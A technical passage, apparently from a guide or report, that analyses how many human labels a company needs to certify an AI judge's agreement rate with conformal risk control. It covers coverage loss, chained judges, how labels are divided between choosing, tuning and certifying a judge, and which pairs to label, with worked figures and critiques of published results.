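With 20 labels and a 5% limit, the method has to accept nearly the whole batch or none of it. With 500 labels, it can select a small group of very confident verdicts. The 2.0% in the last row is 10 of 500 calibration items, the same minimum as in *SCOPE*.

The company has to collect the whole batch before it accepts any pairs, because the cut-off depends on every pair in it. That is easy with a million stored pairs, but awkward when the judge has to answer as each pair arrives.

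For graded ratings, Bai and Jin replace the p-value with an e-value, a non-negative number E built from the calibration set so that its product with the new item's unknown loss L averages at most 1. If the company accepts an item only when E is at least 1/α, then

$$E[L\cdot\mathbf 1\{\mathrm{E}\ge1/\alpha\}]\;\le\;\alpha\,E[L\cdot\mathrm{E}]\;\le\;\alpha .$$

This limits the accepted loss averaged over the whole population of items, including those on which the judge abstains. Bai and Jin limit the loss per accepted item by combining e-values across a batch, much as Gui and colleagues combine p-values.

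## How much coverage is lost when the calibration set is small?

If the company knew the true disagreement risk at every threshold, it would use the loosest threshold that met its target. The coverage at that threshold is the ideal coverage. With limited labels, the company has to certify a stricter threshold, and the loss is the ideal coverage minus the certified coverage. This loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. With too few labels, the company usually can't certify any threshold.

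### What more labels can't recover

Some abstention has nothing to do with the number of labels. Suppose the judge's risk at full coverage is μ, which is above the limit α. The best possible confidence score would rank every agreement above every disagreement. The company could then accept all the agreements, plus as many disagreements as the limit allows, and the judge would still have to abstain on a share

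$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the items. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* proves that no method can abstain on less, whatever its score and however many labels it has. One of its examples is a 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names in text with an average loss of 24%. With a 10% limit, the system has to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a loss of 42%, the minimum is 35.6%.

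Real scores rank some disagreements above agreements, so the ideal coverage is lower than this minimum suggests. Take a judge whose disagreement risk at coverage c is

$$r(c)=0.02+0.16\,c .$$

The judge disagrees with people on about 2% of its most confident verdicts and on 18% of all verdicts. Its risk reaches 10% at 50% coverage, which is therefore the ideal coverage for a 90% agreement target. By the formula above, even a perfect score would leave 9% of pairs without a verdict. The other 41 points of abstention come from the score ranking verdicts imperfectly, so a better score could recover some of them even though more labels would not help.

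### The size of the loss

The planning formula started from a cut-off: the exact test passes when the observed disagreement rate is at or below roughly α − z(δ)√(α(1 − α)/m). The observed rate is about as likely to fall above the true risk as below it. A threshold therefore has even odds of passing when its true risk equals the cut-off. Writing ĉ for the coverage at which this happens, and nĉ for the accepted count,

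$$r(\hat c)=\alpha-z(\delta)\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n\hat c}} .$$

At the ideal coverage c*, the risk is exactly α. If the risk curve is roughly straight between the two points, with slope s, then r(ĉ) = α − s(c* − ĉ). Substituting this gives the loss:

$$c^*-\hat c\;\approx\;\frac{z(\delta)}{s}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n\hat c}} .$$

The square root times z(δ) is the safety margin the test requires in the disagreement rate. Dividing this margin by the slope converts it into coverage.

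Because ĉ appears on both sides of the formula, the quickest way to solve it is by trial. For the judge above with 500 labels at 90/90, a guess of 31% coverage gives 155 accepted pairs and a margin of 1.28 × 0.3/√155, or 3.1 percentage points. Dividing that margin by 0.16 gives a coverage loss of 19 points, which reduces coverage from 50% to 31% and so matches the guess.

| Labels n | Typical certified coverage | Loss |
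|---|---|---|
| 100 | usually nothing | 50 points |
| 500 | 31% | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 38% | 12 points |
| 2,000 | 42% | 8 points |
| 5,000 | 45% | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 46% | 4 points |

Increasing the calibration set from 500 labels to 2,000 cuts the lost coverage by more than half. Four times as many labels would halve the loss if it shrank only with the square root of the number of labels. It shrinks further because, at higher coverage, a larger share of the labels counts toward certifying the threshold.

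These figures are for a single threshold fixed in advance. Testing a short, well-spaced sequence of thresholds gives nearly the same coverage, but the testing can stop early if a threshold fails by chance. A Bonferroni correction, which divides δ among the thresholds, loses much more coverage. With 2,000 labels, it lowers typical coverage from 42% to 33% for ten thresholds and to 23% for a hundred. With 500 labels, the company would usually certify no threshold in either case.

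### Why a flat risk curve costs more

The slope s matters as much as the margin. Compare the judge above with a second one whose risk is

$$r(c)=0.06+0.08\,c .$$

Both judges have an ideal coverage of 50% for a 90% target, but the company has to give up twice as much coverage with the second judge as with the first to gain the same safety margin. The second judge disagrees with people less often overall, on 14% of all pairs compared with 18% for the first. But its confidence score separates good verdicts from bad ones less well, so its risk falls more slowly as the threshold rises.

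With 2,000 labels, the typical certified coverage is 42% for the first judge and 31% for the second. With 500 labels, it is 31% for the first, while the second usually gets no certificate. With unlimited labels, the company could choose either judge for this target. With a few hundred, it should choose the first, which has the steeper curve, even though that judge agrees with people less often overall.

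### When nothing passes

With 100 labels, no threshold satisfies the formula for the first judge. At 25% coverage, for example, the safety margin is 7.7 points, which lowers the cut-off to 2.3%, below the true risk of 6%. A stricter threshold lowers the risk but leaves fewer accepted pairs, which widens the margin.

For this judge, the smallest calibration set with a solution has about 310 labels. With fewer labels, typical coverage drops straight from about 17% to zero.

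The exact test gives a similar picture. With 100 labels, a threshold that accepts 22 pairs passes only if the judge agrees with people on all of them. The true risk at that threshold is 5.5%, so the chance of passing is

$$0.945^{22}\approx0.29 .$$

A threshold that accepts 38 pairs can pass with one disagreement, but its risk is 8.1% and its chance of passing is only 18%. With either threshold, the company will probably end up with a judge that abstains on everything. The first threshold gives 22% coverage for about three in ten calibration sets and none for the rest, which averages to 6%.

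In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) found the same all-or-nothing pattern in a related setting. Seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters wrote solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and Balaji used various scores to predict which solutions were right. Each model had 67 to 158 labelled problems for calibration. The certificate used the exact bound with δ = 0.10 divided among up to 20 thresholds. The labels came from automatic grading, but Balaji chose the set sizes to match what experts might label by hand.

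When the error limit was three quarters of a model's overall error rate, only about 10% of calibration sets gave a certificate that accepted any solutions, averaged over 21 combinations of model and score. For 15 of the 21, the share was 10% or less. Mean coverage was 5%, so these certificates covered about half the solutions. For Qwen3.5-4B, with a score based on the probabilities of its own words, mean coverage was 11% because 22% of calibration sets led to about half the solutions being accepted and the other 78% led to none.

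The loss was most striking for Qwen3-8B, which was wrong on about 9% of problems. Balaji set the error limit at roughly the same rate, so the ideal coverage was close to 100%. But with 74 labelled problems, the smallest set of accepted solutions that could pass was 58, all of them correct. About seven of the 74 solutions were wrong, so the score had to place all seven among the bottom 16. The word-probability score did this in 2% of calibration sets, and mean coverage was 2%.

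Much of this loss came from the Bonferroni correction. Balaji also tried fixed-sequence testing, choosing the thresholds from separate training data and starting at one that accepts enough solutions to pass. At the stricter limit, this raised mean coverage from 5% to 16% and the share of calibration sets that produced a certificate from 10% to 28%. Starting from the strictest threshold, which accepted nine solutions, would not have produced a certificate for any limit below about 23%.

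### Certificates that rarely come out

Frequent abstention also weakens what a company can conclude from a certificate it does get. A false certificate is possible only if the procedure issues one, so

$$P(\text{certificate is false}\mid\text{one is issued})\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{P(\text{one is issued})} .$$

If δ is 0.10 and the procedure issues a certificate for 20% of calibration sets, up to half of the issued certificates could be false. If it issues one for 10% or less, all of them could be false. The guarantee would still hold, because total abstention counts as a success.

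Balaji tested the certification procedure in a simulation where the true risk was known. With 78 labels, a moderately good score and a limit of half the overall error rate, the procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were false. With 154 labels, a better score and a looser limit, it issued one in 56% of draws, and only 0.3% of those were false. False certificates never occurred in more than 0.3% of all draws, far below the permitted 10%.

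In nearly all settings, the median true risk among false certificates was only 4% to 12% above the limit in relative terms, or 10.4% to 11.2% for a 10% limit. A threshold that rarely passes can still meet the target. In the 100-label example, the threshold that passes 29% of the time has a true risk of 5.5%, which meets the target, but the company can't know that from the certificate alone. A company that expects to pass only rarely should get more labels or accept a lower agreement target.

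### What 500 labels gave in practice

The best-known coverage figures for AI judges come from Jung and colleagues, who used 1,000 random splits with δ = 0.1. Their chain ran Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. It was calibrated on 500 labels for TL;DR and Chatbot Arena, and on 392 for Auto-J, a smaller benchmark that allows ties. The table compares the chain with GPT-4 using an uncorrected threshold, chosen from the observed disagreement alone.

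| Dataset and target | Certified chain: coverage | Certified chain: met target | GPT-4, uncorrected: coverage | GPT-4, uncorrected: met target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

On TL;DR, the certified chain covered 2 points less than uncorrected GPT-4 but met the target almost twice as often. On Chatbot Arena, it covered 2.3 points more. These differences don't isolate the effect of certification, because the two systems use different judges and the chain has three chances to find a confident verdict on each pair. With the same judge, score and labels, certification can never increase coverage, because any threshold that passes the exact test also passes the uncorrected rule.

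The certified and uncorrected results may differ in their confidence scores as well as their judges. Mistral-7B comes first in the chain, so its calibration uses all 500 labels. In the certified chain, it settled 23.7% of the accepted Chatbot Arena pairs, or about 15% of all pairs. Alone with an uncorrected threshold, it covered 0.0%. On TL;DR, it settled about 16% of all pairs in the chain and 5.6% alone, and on Auto-J 21% and 12.1%. With the same confidence score, the uncorrected rule would have covered at least as much as the certified one. The most likely explanation is that the uncorrected thresholds used a weaker score, which would make certification appear to lose less coverage than it does.

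Much of GPT-4's abstention on Auto-J was unavoidable. It agreed with people on only 63.2% of items when it never abstained, so with an 80% agreement target, even a perfect confidence score would leave 21% of items without a verdict.

### Averages that are too close to the target

Jung and colleagues also report results that conflict with each other. They ran the chain on Chatbot Arena with one, two, three and five simulated annotators. Average agreement on the test pairs was 85.2%, 85.7%, 85.5% and 85.8%, just above the 85% target, yet the chain met the target in 90% to 91% of splits. Coverage was 61% to 63%.

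With 500 labels, 63.2% coverage means about 316 accepted calibration pairs. For an 85% target at 90% confidence, the exact test allows at most 38 disagreements among them, so the observed agreement must be at least 88%. A threshold with a true agreement of 85.8% would pass in only about 15% of calibration sets. The average test agreement should therefore have been closer to 88% than to 85%.

A chain of three judges needs an even wider margin, because each judge must pass a separate test at δ/3 on its own accepted pairs. At the shares reported for five simulated annotators, the three judges would have about 75, 186 and 55 accepted calibration pairs. The tests allow at most 5, 18 and 3 disagreements, or 26 in all, so the overall observed agreement must be at least about 92%.

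The success rates support the same conclusion. With about 300 accepted labels, chance differences between calibration sets should give the true agreement a standard deviation of about 2 points across splits. If 91% of splits are above 85%, the average should then be near 87.7%. An average of 85.2% with 90% of splits above 85% would require a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points.

The pattern also appears at a 90% target in another experiment, where the calibration and test pairs came from different sets of chatbots. Average agreement was 90.1%, coverage was 31.8%, and the chain met the target in 90.7% of splits. At that coverage, there are about 159 accepted labels, and even a single exact test on that many requires nearly 94% observed agreement.

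The description of the method doesn't resolve this conflict, so the code is the place to look for an explanation. The calibration set may have been larger than 500. A margin of 0.8 points would take about 3,300 accepted labels, and the Chatbot Arena set has some 5,200 pairs, but a margin of 0.2 points would take more than 50,000 labels. Other things to check in the code are the level at which it tests each judge, what it does when no threshold passes for a judge, and whether it computes average agreement and success on the same items.

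Until someone explains it, companies should treat these coverages as optimistic for 500 labels. The paper's figures allow a rough correction. The risk curve has a slope of about 0.30 between the 85% and 80% targets. With that slope, the loss formula gives a loss of about 9 points of coverage for a single certificate with 500 labels, which leaves a little over 50% instead of the 61% reported with one simulated annotator. A chain that divides its labels and its δ among three judges would probably cover less than 40%.

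### Why *SCOPE* levels off sooner

Badshah and colleagues tested the *SCOPE* rule, which aims to limit only the average risk, with a 10% limit and calibration sets of 50 to 1,000 labelled pairs. Each result below gives the coverage, followed by the disagreement rate on the test pairs in brackets, both averaged over 500 random splits.

| Judge and benchmark | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
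|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, MT-Bench | 36.0% (6.9%) | 44.2% (8.5%) | 49.9% (9.4%) | 54.1% (10.0%) | 54.8% (9.9%) |
| Llama-70B, RewardBench | 74.3% (7.4%) | 84.9% (8.6%) | 90.1% (9.3%) | 92.7% (9.8%) | 93.3% (9.8%) |
| Qwen-7B, MT-Bench | 18.9% (5.7%) | 22.3% (7.3%) | 23.4% (8.4%) | 24.9% (9.6%) | 24.8% (9.8%) |
| Qwen-14B, Chatbot Arena | 37.3% (6.4%) | 49.5% (8.1%) | 49.0% (8.8%) | 48.0% (9.6%) | 46.6% (9.8%) |

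For Llama-70B, increasing the calibration set from 50 labels to 1,000 adds 19 points of coverage on both MT-Bench and RewardBench, and most of that gain comes by 200 labels. Across all four judges and three benchmarks, coverage with 200 labels is within 6 points of coverage with 1,000. Badshah and colleagues conclude that 200 labels are enough for nearly full coverage.

This conclusion doesn't carry over to a high-probability guarantee. The average rule keeps a reserve of one disagreement, so its safety margin in the disagreement rate is only 1/m, compared with z(δ)√(α(1 − α)/m) for the exact test. Its loss shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, not to the square root. For the judge with risk 0.02 + 0.16c, the typical coverages are:

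| Labels n | Average rule | Exact test, 90/90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | usually nothing |
| 500 | 47% | 31% |
| 2,000 | 49% | 42% |

For Llama-70B on MT-Bench, the *SCOPE* rule covered 7.2% of pairs with a 5% risk limit and 54.3% with a 10% limit. If those coverages are close to ideal and risk rises linearly between them, the same calculation suggests that an exact certificate at 90/90 would typically cover about 35% of pairs with 1,000 labels. With 500 labels, every threshold would have a less than 50% chance of passing. These figures are rough because the risk curve is based on only two points.

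Coverage doesn't always rise with more labels. For Qwen-14B on Chatbot Arena, it peaks at 100 labels and then falls by 3 points. With few labels, the rule sometimes accepts a threshold that is much too loose, and the extra verdicts raise the average coverage. This happens less often as labels accumulate. High average coverage in a small sample can therefore be partly due to bad thresholds.

### How were the empty splits counted?

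The disagreement rates in brackets start well below 10% and rise towards it. Some of this is expected, because a reserve of one disagreement is large when the judge accepts only 20 pairs. The way the program counts splits with no accepted pairs could also explain part of it.

With 50 labels and a 10% limit, a threshold must accept at least ten pairs to pass the *SCOPE* rule. If none passes, the judge abstains on everything, and its disagreement rate is undefined because it gave no verdicts. Badshah and colleagues probably recorded the rate as zero for these splits, because several results from a separate experiment, in which they deliberately corrupted some of the calibration labels, have both a coverage and a risk of 0.000.

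If the program does the same here, the averages for small calibration sets are a poor measure of the risk among the verdicts it accepted. On MT-Bench, Qwen-7B covers only about a quarter of the pairs at a 10% limit, so the risk among its most confident fifth is probably around 9%. With 50 labels, that fifth contains ten pairs, and the judge agrees with people on all ten about 39% of the time. Looser thresholds offer a few more chances to pass. If the program accepted verdicts in half of the splits, an average risk of 5.7% over all splits would mean 11.4% over those splits, which is above the limit.

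The real share of empty splits could be higher or lower. Balaji recommends reporting this share, along with the error rate when the procedure accepts something. Those two numbers would settle the question here, and they matter most in the 50-label column, which looks most attractive to a company with little money for labelling.

### A comparison that changes two things at once

Badshah and colleagues also compared *SCOPE* with the method of Jung and colleagues on MT-Bench, again with a 10% limit:

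| Judge | Exact bound with Simulated Annotators | Average rule with entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 22.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen-14B | 20.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen-32B | 20.1% | 50.2% |
| Llama-70B | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Coverage in the second column is up to 3.2 times that in the first. But the columns differ in both the rule and the confidence score, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

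The score in the first column is a coarse version of Simulated Annotators. Badshah and colleagues used the share of the five simulated people who voted with the majority, instead of averaging probabilities. This share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so there are only three possible thresholds. They report that the test could in effect accept only the pairs on which all five votes agreed, roughly a fifth of the total. The next threshold adds a large block of less certain pairs at once. The average rule would have had the same three thresholds if it had used this score.

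For Llama-70B, the rough estimate above suggests that an exact certificate with the entropy score and 1,000 labels would cover about 35%. Switching from Simulated Annotators to the entropy score would then account for about 18 points of the gap, and switching from the exact certificate to the average rule would account for about 19. If so, a company could close about half of the gap by changing the score, while keeping the high-probability guarantee. Running both scores under both rules on the same calibration sets would replace this guess with a measurement and would need no new labels.

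## How should labels be divided between choosing a judge, tuning its confidence score and certifying it?

Most of the labels should usually go to certification. An AI judge is already trained, so the company only has to choose a model, a prompt and a confidence score. If it compares just a few options, it may not need separate labels for that choice. But if it uses the same labels to choose and to certify, the certification has to account for the choice.

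### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a company writes ten prompts for its judge and sets a threshold for each so that half of all pairs clear it. It labels 600 pairs, so each prompt has about 300 accepted pairs. For a 90% agreement target at 90% confidence, the exact test allows up to 22 disagreements among 300. A prompt with a true disagreement rate of 10% passes 7.0% of the time.

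If all ten prompts have that risk and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.070)^{10}\approx 0.52 .$$

The best of the ten will typically show about 22 disagreements, or 7.3%, although its true rate is 10%. Different prompts for the same judge produce many of the same errors, which lowers the 52%, but the company doesn't know by how much.

The same restriction appears in work on prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers built to contain the right one with a stated probability. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) proves a guarantee for choosing among several calibrated predictors if the selection rule doesn't depend on the calibration data.

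One remedy is to choose on one set of labels and certify on another. *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026) uses three separate sets, for training, tuning and calibration, and computes a new final threshold on the calibration set. The other remedy is to use every label for both jobs and correct the test for the number of options, as with a Bonferroni correction over thresholds. With ten prompts, the company tests each at 0.01 instead of 0.10. It has to count every combination of judge, prompt and threshold it tries as an option.

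### A split of 600 labels

The table compares the two remedies at 50% coverage and 90/90. The last column gives the chance that a prompt with a true risk of 6% passes the final test.

| Use of the 600 labels | Accepted pairs in the final test | Disagreements allowed | Chance of passing at 6% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for both jobs, 4 prompts | 300 | 19 | 65% |
| All for both jobs, 10 prompts | 300 | 18 | 56% |
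| All for both jobs, 100 prompts | 300 | 14 | 20% |
| 100 to choose, 500 to certify | 250 | 18 | 83% |
| 200 to choose, 400 to certify | 200 | 14 | 78% |
| 300 to choose, 300 to certify | 150 | 9 | 59% |
| 400 to choose, 200 to certify | 100 | 5 | 44% |

Separate sets look better here, but the last column assumes the company has already found the 6% prompt. Suppose it has four prompts, one with a risk of 6% and three with 8%. All four meet the target, but the 8% prompts are harder to certify. With 200 labels for choosing, the company sees about 100 accepted pairs per prompt and expects 6 disagreements for the best prompt and 8 for each of the others. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, it picks the best one a little under half the time. Its overall chance of getting a certificate is then about 55%.

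With the correction, any of the four prompts can pass, and the chance that at least one does is about 80% when the prompts are unrelated, much higher than with separate sets. The correction does less well when the prompts are rewordings of each other, because their errors mostly overlap. The best prompt is then easier to identify using a separate set, and the other three add few extra chances to pass. In the extreme case, the chance of passing is about 65% with the correction and close to 78% with separate sets.

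The correction gets stricter as the company tries more prompts. With a hundred prompts, it allows only 14 disagreements in 300. With separate sets, the final test is the same however many prompts the company tried, although the company is more likely to pick a prompt that did well by luck if the list is long and the choosing set is small. If the company trains a confidence score on labels, there is no short list of options to correct for, so it needs separate sets.

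Published advice on the proportions may not suit a company's problem. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of methods for building prediction sets, reports that applied studies commonly use 25% to 33% of their data for calibration, and cites a recommendation of 15% to 30% for one type of classifier. In those studies, the rest of the data has to train a model from scratch. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses the same trade-off for a regression model fitted on one part of the data and calibrated on the other. If the company gave a third of its 600 labels to certification, it would have 200 and, according to the table, a 44% chance of a certificate.

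### What a panel of judges costs in labels

Some companies combine several judges into a panel, which gives them more to fit and more to choose from. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) shows how human labels limit that choice. The study covers choosing a panel, not certifying a threshold. The panel must give a probability for every item rather than abstain, and the study measures success by the average squared error of those probabilities.

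They divide the labels into three blocks:

$$n_H=n_S+n_M+n_V .$$

The first block of labels, n_S, is used to build the candidates by ranking the judges and deciding the order in which to add them. The second, n_M, is used to fit a rule that turns the judges' verdicts into a probability. The third, n_V, is used to pick the winner among the fitted candidates. A further test block, which is not counted in the budget, is used to measure how good the winner is. A company that wants a certificate has to include this fourth block in its budget, because the labels in n_V have already been used to pick the winner.

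The richest rule they consider is a joint table with one cell for every pattern of verdicts. Each cell holds roughly the average human label among items with that pattern. With three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie), seven judges can produce 3⁷ = 2,187 patterns, so a few hundred labels leave most cells empty or nearly empty. The simple rules give each judge a weight or take a plain average. In their theory, the table's estimation error grows in proportion to M ln M / n_M for M equally common patterns, while that of a weighted sum of K judges grows in proportion to √(K/n_M). Adding a judge raises K by one but can triple M.

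Zhu and colleagues tested seven judges, mostly small open models plus DeepSeek V4 Flash, on four benchmarks with 20 to 800 fitting labels and 30 random splits. These are the errors at the largest fitting budget for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Fitting labels | Best single judge | Joint table | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (answer pairs) | 800 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 300 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 0.183 |
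| SummEval (rated summaries) | 800 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| Arena100K (chatbot preferences) | 400 | 0.234 | 0.233 | 0.232 |

The simple rules had the lower error in 16 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and budget. The difference was statistically clear in 11, all in favour of the simple rules. On Arena100K, the closest of the four benchmarks to the company's task, the choice hardly matters. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25 there, and the best single judge's error is within 0.002 of the panel's.

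Adding more judges can increase the table's error. On SummEval, the error was 0.059 with all seven judges and 0.045 when the validation labels were used to choose how many to include (two or three on average).

The table does better than the simple rules when the judges' verdicts are informative only in combination. Zhu and colleagues generated artificial data in which the label depended on whether an odd or even number of six judges voted a certain way, which no weighted sum can capture. With 16 fitting labels, 77% of test items had a pattern of verdicts that was absent from the fitting data, and the table's error was 0.224. With 512 labels, the fitting data included every pattern and the error fell to 0.061. They found little sign of such interactions in the four real benchmarks, where adding products of pairs of judges' verdicts to the simple rules didn't lower the error on any of them.

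The suggested default is to divide labels 1:2:1 between building, fitting and choosing, but the exact ratio made almost no difference. With the total fixed at 500 to 1,400 labels, switching among 1:1:1, 1:2:1, 1:3:1 and 1:1:2 changed the error on each benchmark by at most 0.002. The effect of the number of candidates is more predictable. With C candidates and n_V validation labels, the error from choosing the wrong candidate is at most of order √(ln C / n_V), so going from 21 candidates to 42 takes about 23% more validation labels for the same bound.

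With only a few dozen labels, a full search usually did worse than a simple rule fixed in advance for each type of task. Zhu and colleagues compared the two with 16 and 64 labels on each benchmark, and the search had the higher error in seven of the eight cases. On RewardBench with 64 labels, the search's error was 0.032 and the fixed rule's was 0.025.

These budgets also overstate the number of human judgements. The three pairwise benchmarks include each pair twice, once in each order, so 800 labels probably represent about 400 human preferences. Using both orders is reasonable for fitting, but each pair can count only once in the exact test.

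### Certifying a chain of judges

Jung and colleagues chained judges, asking the cheapest first, to save on model calls. On Chatbot Arena with an 80% agreement target, a chain ending in GPT-4 cost 21.5% as much as sending every pair to GPT-4. A chain without GPT-4 cost 12.6% as much, but its coverage was 68.3% instead of 77.6%. Chains need more human labels, because each judge needs its own certificate.

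With 500 labelled pairs, three judges and a 90/90 target, their procedure might go like this (the counts are invented):

1. The company tests thresholds for the first judge on all 500 pairs, from strict to loose, at a third of the permitted error, 0.10/3 ≈ 0.033. The loosest threshold that passes accepts 100 pairs.
2. It removes those 100 pairs and tests the second judge on the other 400, again at 0.033. The threshold it certifies accepts 140.
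3. It tests the third judge on the remaining 260 pairs at 0.033. The threshold it certifies accepts 60.
4. The last 200 pairs get no verdict, so the chain's coverage is 60%.

The chain's disagreement risk is an average of the three judges' risks, weighted by how many pairs each one settles, so it can't exceed the highest of the three. The chance that at least one judge is falsely certified is at most 3 × 0.033 = 0.10, so the guarantee holds for the whole chain with at least 90% confidence.

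At 0.033, each judge needs at least 33 accepted pairs of its own instead of 22. The last column below shows how often each of these thresholds would pass if its true risk were 4%.

| Judge | Pairs it sees | Pairs it accepts | Disagreements allowed | Chance of passing at 4% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 100 | 4 | 63% |
| Second | 400 | 140 | 7 | 80% |
| Third | 260 | 60 | 1 | 30% |

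The third judge is the strongest and most expensive, but the evidence for it is the weakest. It settles 12% of all pairs, so the company needs about 275 labels to expect 33 accepted pairs. It also receives only the pairs that were hard for the other two judges, so its true risk may well be above 4%.

The three shares of δ don't have to be equal. The company can use unlabelled pairs to estimate how many each judge will accept, and give the third judge a larger share before looking at any labels. With shares of 0.024, 0.022 and 0.054, the third judge is allowed two disagreements instead of one, which raises its chance of passing from 30% to 57%. The second judge is then allowed only six, which lowers its chance from 80% to 67%. The first judge's limit stays at four.

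The company can save more labels if it fixes all three thresholds before looking at the labels. The chain is then a single rule that either accepts a pair or abstains, so one exact test at the full significance level covers it. That test allows 22 disagreements among the 300 accepted pairs, while the three separate tests allow 12 in total, and only if each judge stays within its own limit. If the true disagreement rate is 4% for every judge, the single test passes more than 99% of the time. To search for more coverage, the company can loosen all three thresholds together in a preset sequence. This certificate is weaker in one respect, because it covers only the chain as a whole, and the chain can pass with one bad judge if the other two are good.

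Testing the chain as a whole also avoids a gap in the proof by Jung and colleagues. They treat the pairs left for the second judge as a fresh sample, but the first judge's threshold, which determines those pairs, depends on the labels. The search for that threshold stopped because there were too many disagreements just below it, and those pairs go to the second judge. The second judge's sample therefore contains slightly too many pairs on which the first judge was wrong. If the two judges tend to be wrong on the same pairs, the second test is a little too strict, which is harmless. The proof doesn't cover the opposite case, where the judges tend to be wrong on different pairs and the test is a little too lenient.

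### A better score or more certification labels?

A score that better separates agreements from disagreements lowers the disagreement risk at the same coverage, so the company needs fewer labels. The next table illustrates this for a judge that disagrees with people on 15% of all pairs. It uses the planning formula at 50% coverage, 90/90 and 80% power, and assumes that the scores for agreements and disagreements follow normal curves of the same width. The score's ranking quality is measured by how often it places an agreement above a disagreement.

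| Ranking quality of the score | Disagreement risk at 50% coverage | Accepted pairs needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 9.6% | about 28,000 | over 50,000 |
| 0.70 | 7.9% | about 820 | about 1,640 |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | about 230 | about 470 |
| 0.80 | 4.5% | about 100 | about 210 |

Going from 0.70 to 0.75 saves more than a thousand labels. These counts are rough because real scores don't follow normal curves exactly, but published differences between scores are often at least this large.

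Some improvements require no labels. In tests by Badshah and colleagues, asking Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence in words gave a ranking quality between 0.48 and 0.50 on three benchmarks, no better than guessing. Predictive probability reached 0.66 to 0.73 on the same pairs. Under the model above, the entropy score's gain in ranking quality from 0.70 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench would cut the labels needed from about 1,640 to about 280.

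Simulated Annotators typically needs 25 labels for its examples, which the company has to keep out of the calibration set. Jung and colleagues found that it helped weak judges most. On AlpacaEval, it raised Mistral-7B from 0.46 to 0.63 and GPT-3.5 from 0.58 to 0.63. On TL;DR, it raised GPT-4 only from 0.73 to 0.76. Most of the cost is in model calls. On Chatbot Arena, going from one simulated person to five made their chain more than four times as expensive and added 2.3 points of coverage. None of the scores Jung and colleagues based on 20 written-out chains of reasoning per pair ranked Mistral-7B's verdicts better than Simulated Annotators did.

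Tuning competes with certification for labels mainly when it involves training a score. The margin-adaptive score by Jin and colleagues raised Llama3-70B on Chatbot Arena from 0.74 to 0.79. For the 15% judge, a gain of that size would cut the certification labels from about 630 to about 250. But the training used some 3,000 labelled examples, about eight times the number saved. Training a score therefore makes sense only if the labels already exist or the company will recalibrate the same judge on the same task many times. Jin and colleagues trained a separate network for each judge and dataset, so a company that changes its judge would probably have to start again.

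Even choosing between ready-made scores can take more than 100 labelled pairs. With 100 pairs, of which 15 are disagreements, an estimate of ranking quality has a standard error of about 0.07. That is precise enough to identify a useless score, but not to reliably tell 0.70 from 0.75.

The same arithmetic gives a rough test of whether to move labels from certification to development. In the 600-label example, the company had a 78% chance of passing with 400 certification labels and a 6% risk. If it moves another 100 labels to development, its chance stays at 78% only if the extra development lowers the risk to 5% at the same coverage. For the 15% judge, that means raising the ranking quality by 0.03 or 0.04. Switching to a better ready-made score can do that, but 100 more training examples probably can't.

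## Which items should be labelled, and how many people should label each?

In the running example, 200 of the company's 500 labels provided no evidence about the threshold it certified. The company could have identified those pairs before labelling them, because it can get the judge's confidence scores without human labels.

### Labelling only the pairs a threshold accepts

The judge has to score all million pairs anyway. If it does so before people label any, the company knows the exact coverage of every threshold in that pool. It can then ask people to label only a random sample of the pairs above the loosest threshold it plans to test. These are still a random sample of the accepted pairs, so the exact test works as before, but no labels go to pairs that every tested threshold would reject.

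Labelling only pairs above the threshold halves the number of labels needed at 50% coverage. For a threshold with a true risk of 6%, the company needs 214 labels instead of 428 for an 80% chance of a 90/90 certificate. If it instead keeps all 500 labels in the running example and takes them only from pairs above 0.80, its chance of certifying that threshold at 95% confidence rises from 80% to 94%, again assuming a true risk of 6%.

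The drawback appears when no threshold in the labelled range passes. The company then has no certificate, and because it has no labels for the pairs below the range, it doesn't know how often the judge agrees with people overall. It would want that figure before choosing a lower target or a different judge. To get it, the company has to label the rejected pairs too, which at 50% coverage brings the total back to 428. Even with these extra labels, it can't validly test looser thresholds at the full δ, because fixed-sequence testing has already stopped.

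Labelling in stages saves the company money if a threshold fails. The company draws a list of 500 random pairs and has people label only those above its strictest threshold. If that threshold passes, they label the pairs between it and the next threshold, and so on. In the running example, the first stage takes 150 labels, the second 150 more and the third 100 more. Testing stops at the third threshold, so the company pays for 400 labels instead of 500. If the first threshold had failed, it would have paid for only 150.

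Staging doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as the company fixes the length of the list in advance. A false certificate can still be issued only if the first bad threshold in the order passes. That depends on how people would label the pairs on the list, even if the company never collects those labels.

### Labelling some pairs more often than others

A company might also want to have people label more of the doubtful pairs, since disagreements are more likely among them. If it then counts disagreements as usual, it will overestimate the risk, whereas if it favours easy pairs, it will underestimate it and may issue a false certificate.

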